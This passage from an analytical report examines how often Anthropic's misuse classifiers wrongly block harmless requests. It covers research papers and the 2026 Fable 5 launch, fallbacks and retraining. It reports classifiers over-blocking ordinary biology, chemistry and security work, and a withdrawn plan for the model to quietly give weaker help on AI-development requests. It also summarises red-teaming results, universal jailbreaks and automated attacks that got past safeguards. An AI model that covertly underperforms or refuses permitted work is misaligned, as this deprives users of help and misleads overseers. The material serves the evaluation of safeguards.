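Piet and colleagues found conditions in which the method failed. When they started from one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained classifier could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. At 1 percent, it caught 97.5 percent of attacks, slightly fewer than the 98.0 percent without retraining. When they retrained it every two months instead of weekly, detection fell to 96.3 percent. When they started from a full month of labels but kept only the half of the new data the classifier was least certain about, detection fell from 99.8 to 97.8 percent.

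Production traffic would be a harder test, because attacks are much rarer there than in their dataset, where they made up about a sixth of the prompts. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, nearly all the prompts their classifier flagged were real attacks. In the earlier example of general traffic, where 10 in every million exchanges were harmful, 491 of 500 flags were wrong. Self-training on those flags would add 491 harmless exchanges labelled harmful to the training data, along with 9 real attacks (own calculation). The feedback loop with the allowed list instead uses wrong blocks as examples of harmless content, but someone has to identify them first.

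The attackers in the dataset also weren't trying to get past this classifier, whereas red teamers in a retraining round are. Against two types of automatically generated attack absent from the training data, the self-trained classifier caught only 10 and 14 percent of the prompts that produced harmful answers. Piet and colleagues built a second detector for such cases. It extracts the suspected jailbreak from a prompt, combines it with ten other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. This detector caught 51 and 79 percent of the same prompts.

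Using both detectors on the main dataset raised detection from 99.8 to 99.9 percent, but false positives rose from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. On a million harmless requests, that is 1,000 more wrong blocks. Piet and colleagues suggest using the second detector mainly to show human analysts possible new attacks, which they could add to the training data.

### Checking a new version before release

A developer should compare the old and new versions separately on each kind of harmless request and each kind of attack. Kramár and colleagues report false positives for ordinary short prompts, hard negatives, conversations with several turns, and long inputs from random traffic. They also separate missed attacks into five groups, including long inputs and existing jailbreaks. The table gives an example of such a comparison, using invented figures.

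| Test set | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Short harmless requests blocked | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Long harmless requests blocked | 0.07% | 0.20% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects blocked | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Older attacks caught | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| New attacks caught | 0% | 97% |

If long requests make up 5 percent of harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate falls from 0.051 to 0.048 percent, even though people who paste in long documents are wrongly blocked nearly three times as often. The developer could add long harmless documents to the training data and retrain before release.

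The test sets must not contain prompts from the training data. This is easy to get wrong after using the feedback loop, because the requests that the old version wrongly blocked are the obvious ones to test again. If the developer has already used them to write new training examples, a good result on them is weak evidence that the new version handles similar requests correctly. One solution is to split the wrongly blocked requests at random, using half to improve the classifier and half to test it. Kramár and colleagues go further and draw their test sets from different sources than the sets they use to choose thresholds.

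The developer also has to test the complete product, because errors outside the classifier can undo its decisions. In one apparent universal jailbreak reported during Sharma and colleagues' first red-teaming programme, the classifier had flagged the content, but a fault in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens. Software faults could also cause wrong blocks, for example if the live product formatted conversations differently from the training data.

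Developers need to recheck a probe whenever they change the model it guards, even if nobody has found a new attack. The probe's weights are fit to one model's activations, and the same harmless question may produce different activations, and so a different score, in the new model.

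## Refusal rates Anthropic reported from 2025 to January 2026

Anthropic's two papers on these classifiers report seven refusal rates for production traffic, from about 44 percent to 0.036 percent. The first three rows of the table come from Sharma and colleagues and the other four from Cunningham and colleagues. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Subjects covered | Guarded model | Rate | Unit and sample | Attack test |
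|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 44% | Claude.ai traffic refused; sample size not given | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Improved version | CBRN | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic refused; sample size not given | Fewer old red-team prompts succeeded than against the prototype (0.5%) |
| Chemical-weapons classifiers | Chemical weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.38 points | Added to Claude's own refusals; 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 4.4% of generated attacks succeeded |
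| Last generation | CBRN | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% | Queries refused; first week after deployment | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | CBRN | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% | Queries refused; first week after deployment | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | CBRN | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% | Queries refused; first week after deployment | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system | CBRN | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% | Queries refused; shadow deployment, December 2025 | 1 in 198,000 |

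The attack tests also varied. The old red-team prompts worked on Claude without classifiers only about 14 percent of the time, because their writers had reworded the target questions to get past the prototype. The generated attacks on the chemical-weapons system worked on Claude without classifiers 86 percent of the time. The success rates of 0.5 percent in the first test and 4.4 percent in the second are therefore weak evidence of which system was stronger.

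The prototype's record against attacks also came from a system that refused almost half of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues estimated that people spent about 4,700 hours attacking it, with a wide margin of error. In the public demo of February 2025, the 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on a chemical-weapons version, according to Anthropic, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. The demo system probably blocked far fewer harmless requests than the prototype, although Anthropic gave no rate for it. The demo was also easier to attack in one respect, because participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough.

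### Why the seven rates are not one series

Almost every row in the table differs from the one above it in more than the quality of the classifier. Better classifiers may therefore explain only part of the apparent drop in wrong blocks, by a factor of nearly a thousand from the top row to the bottom.

Between the second and third rows, the rules shrink from four kinds of weapon to one. A classifier whose rules don't cover biology has no reason to block biologists' harmless requests, so some of the fall from 1.74 to 0.38 percent would have happened without any improvement. The two figures may also measure different things, because Sharma and colleagues don't say whether the 1.74 percent includes requests that Claude would have refused by itself. If it does, and Claude alone refused a hypothetical 1 percent of traffic, the improved version added only 0.74 percentage points. The later figure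 would then be about half the earlier one, instead of less than a quarter.

Between the figure of 0.38 percentage points and the next one, 0.073 percent, the scope returned to all four kinds of weapon, which should have raised the rate. The measure also changed from added refusals per conversation to blocks per query, and nobody outside Anthropic can work out the net effect of the two changes.

The traffic may also differ. The 2025 sample came from Claude.ai alone, whereas Cunningham and colleagues describe theirs only as production traffic, without naming the products. The mix of products can change the overall rate considerably. In a made-up example, a classifier blocks 0.09 percent of queries in a chat product and 0.01 percent in a coding tool. With equal traffic from both, the overall rate is 0.05 percent. If the coding tool grows to 80 percent of queries, the overall rate drops to 0.026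 percent, even though the classifier and the rate within each product stay the same.

One comparison in the 2025 paper holds nearly everything fixed. Sharma and colleagues ran several kinds of safeguard on the same 5,000 conversations. These included Claude 3.5 Sonnet used as a classifier with only written instructions, with instructions to reason first, and with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers added the fewest refusals. This is better evidence for the value of training than any comparison between rows of the table.

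### The fall from 0.38 to 0.05

The 87 percent drop that Anthropic announced in January 2026 skips the three systems in between, and they change the picture considerably.

Cunningham and colleagues' "last-generation" system is their own implementation of the 2025 design, with separate input and output classifiers. It refused 0.073 percent of production queries. About 0.31 of the 0.33 points between the two headline figures had therefore disappeared before the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe was added (own calculation). Stricter calibration on WildChat may explain much of this, and changes in unit, model and traffic the rest. The new designs account for at most the drop from 0.073 to 0.050 percent, a reduction of about 32 percent.

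The exchange classifier roughly halved the refusal rate of the older design, the cascade left it almost unchanged, and the final system raised it by 39 percent, from about 360 to about 500 refusals per million queries. The increase may come partly from the users of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the published figures are not evidence that the last redesign reduced wrong blocks.

The final system needed only 3.5 percent of the computing that the last-generation system used, while the cascade needed 27.8 percent. The final system also had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query, about a quarter of the last generation's. A developer could reasonably accept 140 more refusals per million queries in exchange for these improvements.

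The attack result is the less certain part of that trade-off, because it depends on a single vulnerability. If the final system had been as easy to break as the last-generation one, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12 percent of the time (own calculation). The paper's other measures are mixed. The one successful attack on the final system took 30 hours to find, while the only attack that got answers to all eight questions from the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

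Before red teaming the cascade, Anthropic changed the test by replacing four of the eight target questions, showing participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and raising the top reward to $35,000. Better-informed and better-paid attackers should find more vulnerabilities per query, so the comparison may understate how much the two later systems improved. It could also overstate the improvement if the new questions were harder to get answered.

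### What Anthropic said when it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic also made claims about false positives at two model releases in 2025. One was Claude Opus 4, released in May, the first model it deployed under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against misuse for CBRN weapons and against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that false positives fell significantly between research and production and that Anthropic expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, but it gives no rate. It also describes checking stored conversations afterwards with slower, more accurate monitors, which would allow Anthropic to estimate the rate, so it has presumably had an estimate since then.

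In the same report, Anthropic concedes that the protections often withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, though they were not meant to. Its shorter announcement says only that they may do so incidentally. The classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, so Claude itself may have made many of the refusals about sarin. A flag rate would leave out refusals by Claude itself, though a user would hardly care which part of the system refused.

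Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, published in September 2025, claims that the company had cut false positives by a factor of ten since it first described the classifiers, and by a factor of two since Claude Opus 4. The announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, but the later paper allows a rough check. If the starting rate was 0.38 percent, a tenfold reduction gives 0.038 percent, which is the exchange classifier's production rate. Doubling that gives 0.076 percent, close to the last-generation system's 0.073 percent.

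The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic was using the same measurements. In the red teaming, the last-generation system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, not Opus 4. However, Anthropic had tested its launch classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 before putting them on Opus 4, and had released Sonnet 3.7 under the older, lighter protections. The 0.073 percent therefore plausibly comes from traffic on Opus 4 in the week of its launch. But this doesn't explain why Cunningham and colleagues describe rules for all four kinds of weapon, when the launch classifiers covered only biology.

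If this reading is right, the factor of two is more trustworthy than the factor of ten. The factor of two compares flag rates per query on WildChat for systems set to the same limit, while the factor of ten mixes units in the same way as the 87 percent. This reading also means that the headline reduction fell from 90 percent (tenfold) in September 2025 to 87 percent in January 2026. Anthropic did not point this out, but it is what one would expect if the final system refuses slightly more than the one before it.

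Anthropic did not claim in either announcement that it had solved the problem. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, an Anthropic help page for programmers, warns that the filters are still being refined and can produce false positives. When the filters interrupted a conversation with Sonnet 4.5, users could continue it with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that Anthropic considered less risky. Customers in cybersecurity or biological research could ask to join an allowlist. These arrangements make a wrong block less disruptive without changing the refusal rate, which counts a block the same whether the user loses ten seconds switching models or abandons the work.

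Anthropic also said in May that it aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks of learning about a new jailbreak. At that pace, several retraining rounds could have taken place between one published rate and the next. All seven figures describe redesigned systems, and none shows how a single round of retraining on new attacks changed how often harmless requests were blocked.

### Lower rates in production than on WildChat

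Cunningham and colleagues set both the last-generation system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, but both refused a smaller share of production traffic. Most differences between test data and real use make a classifier look better in the test. Here both did better in production, which is welcome but needs some explanation.

WildChat probably contains more requests that a CBRN classifier should block than paying customers' traffic does. The 54 jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues found there made up 0.27 percent of their sample, nearly three times the 0.1 percent limit. Few of those jailbreaks are likely to have been about weapons of mass destruction, but a classifier trained on jailbreaks might flag them because of their style. Some of the 0.1 percent may therefore be correct, or at least understandable, blocks of requests that paying customers don't make.

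Inputs on Claude.ai are much longer than WildChat prompts and so more likely to set off a false alarm, which should have raised the production rates relative to the WildChat rate. Either this effect was small for these systems or other differences outweighed it. One such difference could be the unit counted. The production rates are shares of queries, and if the WildChat rate is a share of whole conversations, that alone will make it higher.

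The cascade's calibration explains its rate of 0.036 percent. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the second classifier on its own, so the full cascade can refuse no more than 0.1 percent of WildChat and will usually refuse less. They don't report a WildChat rate for the full cascade or for the final system.

The ratio between refusal rates on WildChat and on production traffic differs from system to system. If each system's two rates scaled in proportion, a developer who wanted to refuse 0.1 percent of production queries would have to set the last-generation system to refuse about 0.14 percent of WildChat and the exchange classifier to refuse about 0.26 percent (own calculation). A developer who applied one system's ratio to the other would miss the target by almost a factor of two.

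### Refusals in chemistry

A low overall refusal rate helps the average user, but some users are blocked more often. The only published results by field come from the chemical-weapons classifiers of 2025. They raised the refusal rate by 3.4 percentage points on chemistry conversations from WildChat, about nine times the 0.38-point increase on general Claude.ai traffic. The chemistry figure is based on 34 extra refusals, so chance alone could put it anywhere from about 2.4 to 4.8 points (own calculation).

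Sharma and colleagues treat these 34 as false positives and describe the conversations as benign. But they instructed the model that selected the conversations to check only whether someone was requesting chemistry information, not whether the request was harmless, and they listed acquiring and transporting chemicals among the topics to include. A few of the blocks may well have been correct. The selection is also broad enough to include questions about storing bleach, so 3.4 points is closer to a rate for the general public than for professional chemists.

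The exam questions separate the two groups better. The classifier wrongly blocked 1.50 percent of the chemistry questions from MMLU and 26.05 percent of those from GPQA. The explanation given is that judging advanced material takes more knowledge of chemistry than the classifier has. It can barely distinguish a question about the multi-step synthesis of a drug from one about the multi-step synthesis of a nerve agent.

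They regard this as a temporary limitation, because larger classifiers generally did better on these questions. But larger classifiers also cost more to run. The prototype's classifiers were built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their replacements on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The second stage of the final system uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model that may know more chemistry despite being small. Cunningham and colleagues don't report results on either exam, so it is unclear whether the rate for advanced questions has improved since 2025. The probe tends to flag harmless scientific requests, which is some reason to doubt that it has.

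A weighted average shows how little the overall rate can reveal about this. The table uses the two exam results and assumes, for illustration, that one request in a thousand is about graduate-level chemistry and one in a hundred is about basic chemistry. The rates for everything else are invented so that the totals match Anthropic's headline figures. All rates are per request.

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Blocked by earlier version | Blocked by later version |
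|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level chemistry | 0.1% | 26.05% | 26.05% |
| Basic chemistry | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Everything else | 98.9% | 0.34% | 0.01% |
| All traffic | 100% | 0.38% | 0.05% |

The overall refusal rate falls by 87 percent, but chemists see no difference. Under the later version, graduate-level chemistry accounts for a thousandth of the traffic and about half of the blocks. A chemist who asks 20 such questions a week can expect about five refusals in that week, while someone who asks 20 questions a week about other things can expect, on average, one refusal in almost ten years (own calculations).

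An overall rate does set a ceiling for each group:

highest possible rate for a group = overall rate / the group's share of traffic

If a classifier blocks 0.05 percent of all requests, it can block at most 0.5 percent of the requests from a group that sends 10 percent of the traffic, which is a useful limit. The limit rises to 5 percent for a group that sends 1 percent of the traffic, and to 50 percent for one that sends 0.1 percent, which is too high to be useful.

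By the same arithmetic, if 2 percent of the 5,000 Claude.ai conversations in the 2025 figures were about chemistry, and the classifiers blocked them as often as chemistry conversations in WildChat, chemistry would explain only three or four of the 19 extra refusals. The true share of chemistry is unknown, but it would have to be about 11 percent to account for all 19 (own calculations). One possible cause of the other refusals is an instruction to the input classifier to flag any dialogue so obfuscated that it is completely unintelligible. Ordinary users also paste in encoded data and badly scanned documents, and a classifier that follows this rule could block this material even if it doesn't mention chemicals.

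## Over-blocking at the launch of Claude Fable 5 and the retraining that followed

Anthropic changed the classifiers on its Fable models three times in the summer of 2026. It tightened the cybersecurity classifier in June, loosened the biology classifier in August, and loosened the cybersecurity classifier in September. Each time it described the effect on harmless requests, but it gave a percentage only for the two reductions in blocking, not for the June increase.

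### The launch in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). A flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, and the user saw a notice. This arrangement is called a fallback.

The rules for biology were far broader than those of Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it broadened them because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and because its models had become much better at real laboratory problems. In one test, the model underlying Fable 5 outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell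 used in gene therapy, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 for the time being.

The cybersecurity classifier covered breaking into systems and other offensive work. Outside testers in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

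Anthropic reported on launch day that the safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average, so the data must come from before general release, perhaps from early-access customers. The figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones.

The share of sessions with fallbacks can't be compared directly with the 0.05 percent of queries that Cunningham and colleagues reported for their final system, because a session may contain many queries. If fallbacks were independent and sessions had 10 exchanges, fallbacks in 5 percent of sessions would mean fallbacks in about 0.5 percent of exchanges, ten times the earlier rate. With 100 exchanges per session, the two rates would be about equal (own calculations, with invented session lengths).

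Under 5 percent of sessions had a fallback for any reason, so if nearly every biology request fell back, sessions with a biology request can't have made up much more than 5 percent of the total. Most users would seldom have noticed a restriction that biologists would have run into in nearly every session.

### What users reported

Complaints began within a day. In Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a reporter asked about the different types of cancer and how cancer misinformation spreads online, and Claude switched to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports the same result from asking what protein is, though the question went through normally later that week.

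Security staff had similar trouble. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, adds that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

These reports prove that the classifiers blocked very ordinary requests, but they can't show how often, because people post about a blocked question on protein and not about the many questions that went through.

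In one test at launch, by contrast, the software security company Endor Labs ran Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks and recorded no content-policy blocks. Zero blocks in 200 tasks is compatible with a true block rate of up to about 1.8 percent (own calculation).

The test may also have missed some fallbacks. Endor Labs ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. An evaluator who looked only for refusals would have counted Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. Endor Labs may well have checked the logs, but readers need to know whether it did to interpret the result.

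Anthropic had expected complaints of this kind. On launch day, Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for its research, told Fortune that the company would block some harmless requests at first and was already working on improvements. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it had put a safe and early release ahead of precise safeguards.

Anthropic argued that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have meant weeks or months of delay. That looks reasonable in hindsight, because the improved version arrived 59 days after the launch. However, Anthropic compared a very broad block only with no release at all. It could also have launched with a somewhat narrower block and accepted more risk, and it has published nothing that would let outsiders judge how much more.

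### A restriction that users could not see

Anthropic initially planned to treat requests differently if they seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with them, without telling users. Anthropic disclosed this plan in the system card, the long safety report that accompanies a model.

Researchers objected at once. Some feared that the restriction would spoil academic work and benchmark tests, and others argued that they could no longer trust any answer from the model. In response, Anthropic announced late on 10 June that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that programmers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change and quoted the company's apology for making the wrong tradeoff, but would have preferred it to drop the restriction entirely.

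The reversal did not itself reduce wrong blocks, but it let people outside Anthropic count them. A researcher who gets a poor answer without a notice will probably blame the model, so a hidden restriction produces no complaints or appeals, and outside tests record a lower score without showing why. With the restriction hidden, Anthropic could still have counted wrong blocks from its own logs, but nobody else could have checked the count.

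### What a fallback costs compared with a refusal

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal. For a harmless request, the loss from a wrong block is

loss = value of the answer Fable 5 would have given − value of what the user gets instead

After a refusal, the second term is zero. Suppose the classifiers wrongly block 100 requests, of which Fable 5 would have handled 90 well and Opus 4.8 would handle 75 well (invented figures). Refusing all 100 loses 90 good answers, while falling back to Opus 4.8 loses 15. By this measure, 600 wrong fallbacks are as harmful as 100 wrong refusals, so a developer that switches from refusals to fallbacks could justify more false positives. This may partly explain why Anthropic was willing to block nearly all of biology.

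Two customers with the same rate of wrong blocks could be affected very differently, depending on which product they used. Anthropic's own apps rerouted flagged requests automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that flagged requests sent through the API were refused unless the programmer had switched on a fallback.

The effect of a fallback to another model also depends on the task. Anthropic claims that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex. The two models might answer a question about protein equally well, but a fallback halfway through a difficult programming job, the kind of work people choose Fable 5 for, could be nearly as bad for the user as a refusal.

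These interventions can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Customers who leave trigger no more fallbacks, so the fallback rate may even improve.

Attackers also lose less from a block when there is a fallback. Someone with a prohibited request still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 provides, so this design is safe only if the weaker model's abilities and its own safeguards keep that help within acceptable limits.

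### The stricter cybersecurity classifier

Fable 5 returned from its suspension on 1 July with the stricter cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic had trained in response to the Amazon report. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier wrongly blocked more routine programming work, as Poireault (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic gave no rate for these blocks before or after the change.

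Anthropic says its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as those to build a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), and ambiguous ones. They also block probably harmless requests as a safety margin. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had got past the classifiers only with requests in that margin.

On this account, Anthropic blocked more of programmers' harmless requests to close a gap in a band it already thought was mostly harmless. One argument for this is that a margin protects the dangerous bands only if it is hard to get into, and an attacker who has found a way through the edge may go further. That argument is harder to assess because Anthropic did not report how many more harmless requests the change blocked.

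In a later post, Anthropic set out four categories of cybersecurity work:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
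| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, incident response | Allow |

Under these rules, the extra blocks on debugging were false positives. The blocks on incident response that Lee described were too, assuming the same rules applied at launch.

It is harder to decide whether a blocked low-risk dual-use request is a false positive. Anthropic doesn't consider this work very concerning and would like to allow much of it, but it deliberately blocks a large fraction. Suppose the classifier blocks 40 benign requests and 60 low-risk dual-use requests in a day (invented figures). It has made 40 false positives if the deliberate blocks count as correct, and 100 if they don't. When Anthropic publishes a false-positive rate for cybersecurity, it needs to say which way it counted.

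Some users mistook the effect of the stricter classifier for a decline in the model itself. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that many people were sure in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. It says an outside benchmarking group then found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. This is one blogger's account, but it fits how fallbacks work. When a classifier wrongly blocks a request and another model answers it, users see a worse answer, and some will miss the notice about the switch.

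### The biology retraining of 7 August

The retraining of the biology classifier is the best-documented round that affected harmless requests. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe in detail the harmless uses it should not block. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules, generated new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still triggered on harmful and dual-use research while letting more harmless requests through. In testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across Anthropic's products.

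Anthropic expected the biggest improvement for everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and it promised doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research. Anthropic planned to offer drug researchers more permissive safeguards through a verification programme.

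At launch, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. One stated purpose was to find and reduce false positives. Samples for earlier classifiers had left out much business traffic, so the retained data could make later estimates more representative. Coverage of business traffic may shrink again, because enterprise customers will be able to keep their data in cloud storage they control, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*.

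The 85 percent reduction covers all fallbacks, including intended ones. As an example with invented counts, suppose that 950 of every 1,000 biology requests fell back at launch, and that 100 of these were dual-use research that Anthropic still wants to block. An 85 percent reduction would leave about 143 fallbacks. If these included all 100 dual-use requests, wrong blocks would have fallen from 850 to 43, or by 95 percent (own calculation), and the published figure would understate the benefit to users with harmless questions.

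If the new classifier lets 30 of the dual-use requests through, 73 of the 143 fallbacks are wrong blocks, and the figure is still 85 percent even though some protection has been lost. The figure also combines the effects of corrected errors and narrower rules, because Anthropic rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier in the same round.

Wrong blocks in biology were also less of a problem for users by August, because blocked questions went to a newer and better model than in June. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in July and made it the fallback for biology in place of Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 itself has no fallback for biology or chemistry, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those fields.

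### Biology's share of fallbacks on each product

The 85 percent fall in biology fallbacks does little for people whose fallbacks have other causes. Total fallbacks, including those for cybersecurity and distillation, reportedly fell by 67 percent on Claude.ai, 55 percent in Cowork (Anthropic's tool for office tasks), 17 percent in Claude Code and 7 percent on the API. These four figures are less well documented than the 85 percent figure but at least consistent with it, because if only the biology classifier changed, and biology fallbacks fell by 85 percent on every product, total fallbacks on each product could have fallen by at most 85 percent.

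Under the same assumptions, the figures reveal how much of the blocking was due to biology:

biology's share of fallbacks before the update = fall in total fallbacks / fall in biology fallbacks

For Claude.ai, this is 67/85, or about 79 percent. The table gives the results for all four products (own calculations).

| Product | Reported fall in total fallbacks | Biology's share before | Biology's share after |
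|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| API | 7% | 8% | 1% |

On Claude.ai, the biology classifier caused about four in five fallbacks, which makes sense because people ask about their health there. Programmers in Claude Code gained little from the retraining, because about four in five of their fallbacks had other causes. The cybersecurity classifier is the most likely one, since Anthropic had tightened it five weeks earlier.

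The shares are approximate because Anthropic reported the 85 percent reduction for its products combined. Claude.ai probably supplied many of the biology fallbacks, so the figure may be close for Claude.ai but far off for the API. If biology fallbacks on the API fell by only 50 percent, biology's share there was 14 percent instead of 8. The Claude.ai estimate is much less uncertain. Biology's share there must have been at least 67 percent, because otherwise even removing every biology fallback could not have reduced the total by 67 percent.

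A small share on the API could understate the problems biologists had there. Companies that work in biology may have tried Fable 5 in June, found that it refused nearly everything, and sent their requests to another model. Their traffic would then be missing from the test.

### Missed attacks after the biology update

Anthropic says the retrained classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use biology, but gives no detection rate before or after the change and no red-teaming result. If the old classifier missed 10 of 1,000 harmful test requests and the new one missed 30 (invented figures), the new one would still generally trigger, but it would miss three times as many harmful requests.

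Anthropic's explanation doesn't establish whether the update made the classifier more lenient, more accurate, or some of both. In its diagram, requests run from clearly harmless on the left to clearly harmful on the right, and the update moves the classifier's boundary to the right. Raising the old classifier's threshold would move the boundary the same way, and would probably let more attacks through. Anthropic also says the classifier became better at telling harmless from dual-use requests, in which case Anthropic could have reduced wrong blocks without catching fewer attacks. To distinguish these possibilities, Anthropic would need to compare the share of attacks that the old and new versions catch.

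Later publications don't fill the gap. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it kept the biology safeguards from Fable 5, so it was evidently still satisfied with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model reports conversations in which a simulated user seeks help with biological weapons, but the testers ran these without the production classifiers, so the results measure only how well the model itself refuses.

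Anthropic may have good reasons for not publishing its biology results, since a detailed account of which attacks succeed would help attackers. But overall detection rates from before and after retraining, measured on a private test set, would reveal very little, and Anthropic has published comparable results for chemical weapons and cybersecurity.

### Fable 5.1 and the 60 percent reduction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September with looser cybersecurity safeguards. MacRumors (2026) and ITPro both report 60 percent fewer false positives. But Logan Kelly, on the blog of the software firm Waxell, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Code users can expect "around 60% fewer interventions per session" on average than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Axios also lists 85 percent fewer interventions for biology and medicine, but this is almost certainly the August reduction reported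 again, since the biology safeguards did not change with Fable 5.1.

Interventions include both correct and mistaken blocks. ITPro quotes Anthropic's explanation that the number of interventions fell partly because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. The new rules allow this in source code, which defenders usually have, but still prohibit it in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with.

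Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times in Claude Code, 30 of them on searches for vulnerabilities in source code. The new rules remove all 30. For the total to fall to 40, the other 70 must also fall to 40, a reduction of 43 percent (own calculation; the 30/70 split is invented). People who search for vulnerabilities benefit from this change as much as they would from a better classifier. But if the old rules prohibited a search, blocking it was correct, so removing that block does not lower the false-positive rate.

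The size of the reduction also depends on the starting point. Kelly's quotation refers to the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which could mean the version that Anthropic had tightened on 30 June. If, for illustration, that tightening raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60 percent cut would bring them down to 60, which is 40 percent below the level at the June launch. The system card confirms that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, so the September change more than reversed the June one.

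The average number of interventions per session can also fall while most affected users see no improvement. In an invented example, one session has 50 interventions and ten others have one each. If the worst session drops to 14, the total falls 60 percent, from 60 to 24, but all 11 sessions are still interrupted.

Anthropic also tested for wrong blocks more directly. It sampled cybersecurity traffic from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. It found that Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than the classifiers for Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking.

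Using traffic from other models helps because Fable 5's users had learned over the summer which requests it would reroute, and many had probably stopped sending them. However, security professionals may give Opus 4.8 different work than they would give Fable 5.1, and the labels depend on a single automated grader.

A second test used traffic that probes had flagged as possible searches for vulnerabilities. On the defensive searches in source code, Fable 5.1 blocked less than Fable 5 and about as much as Opus 5. Because the sample contains only flagged requests, its block rates are useful for comparing classifiers but would greatly overestimate how often ordinary users are blocked.

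### Did the looser cybersecurity rules let more attacks through?

For cybersecurity, but not for biology, Anthropic published results on attacks along with its claim of fewer wrong blocks. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on a set of harmful requests. That score can't show how much they might have weakened on harder attacks, so the adversarial results are more informative.

In one of these, an automated attacker had 400 calls to get the model to complete a task such as encrypting a victim's files. It could see when it was blocked and go back to try another approach. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. The testing company Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 200 requests for information, half of them harmful and half dual-use, and got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

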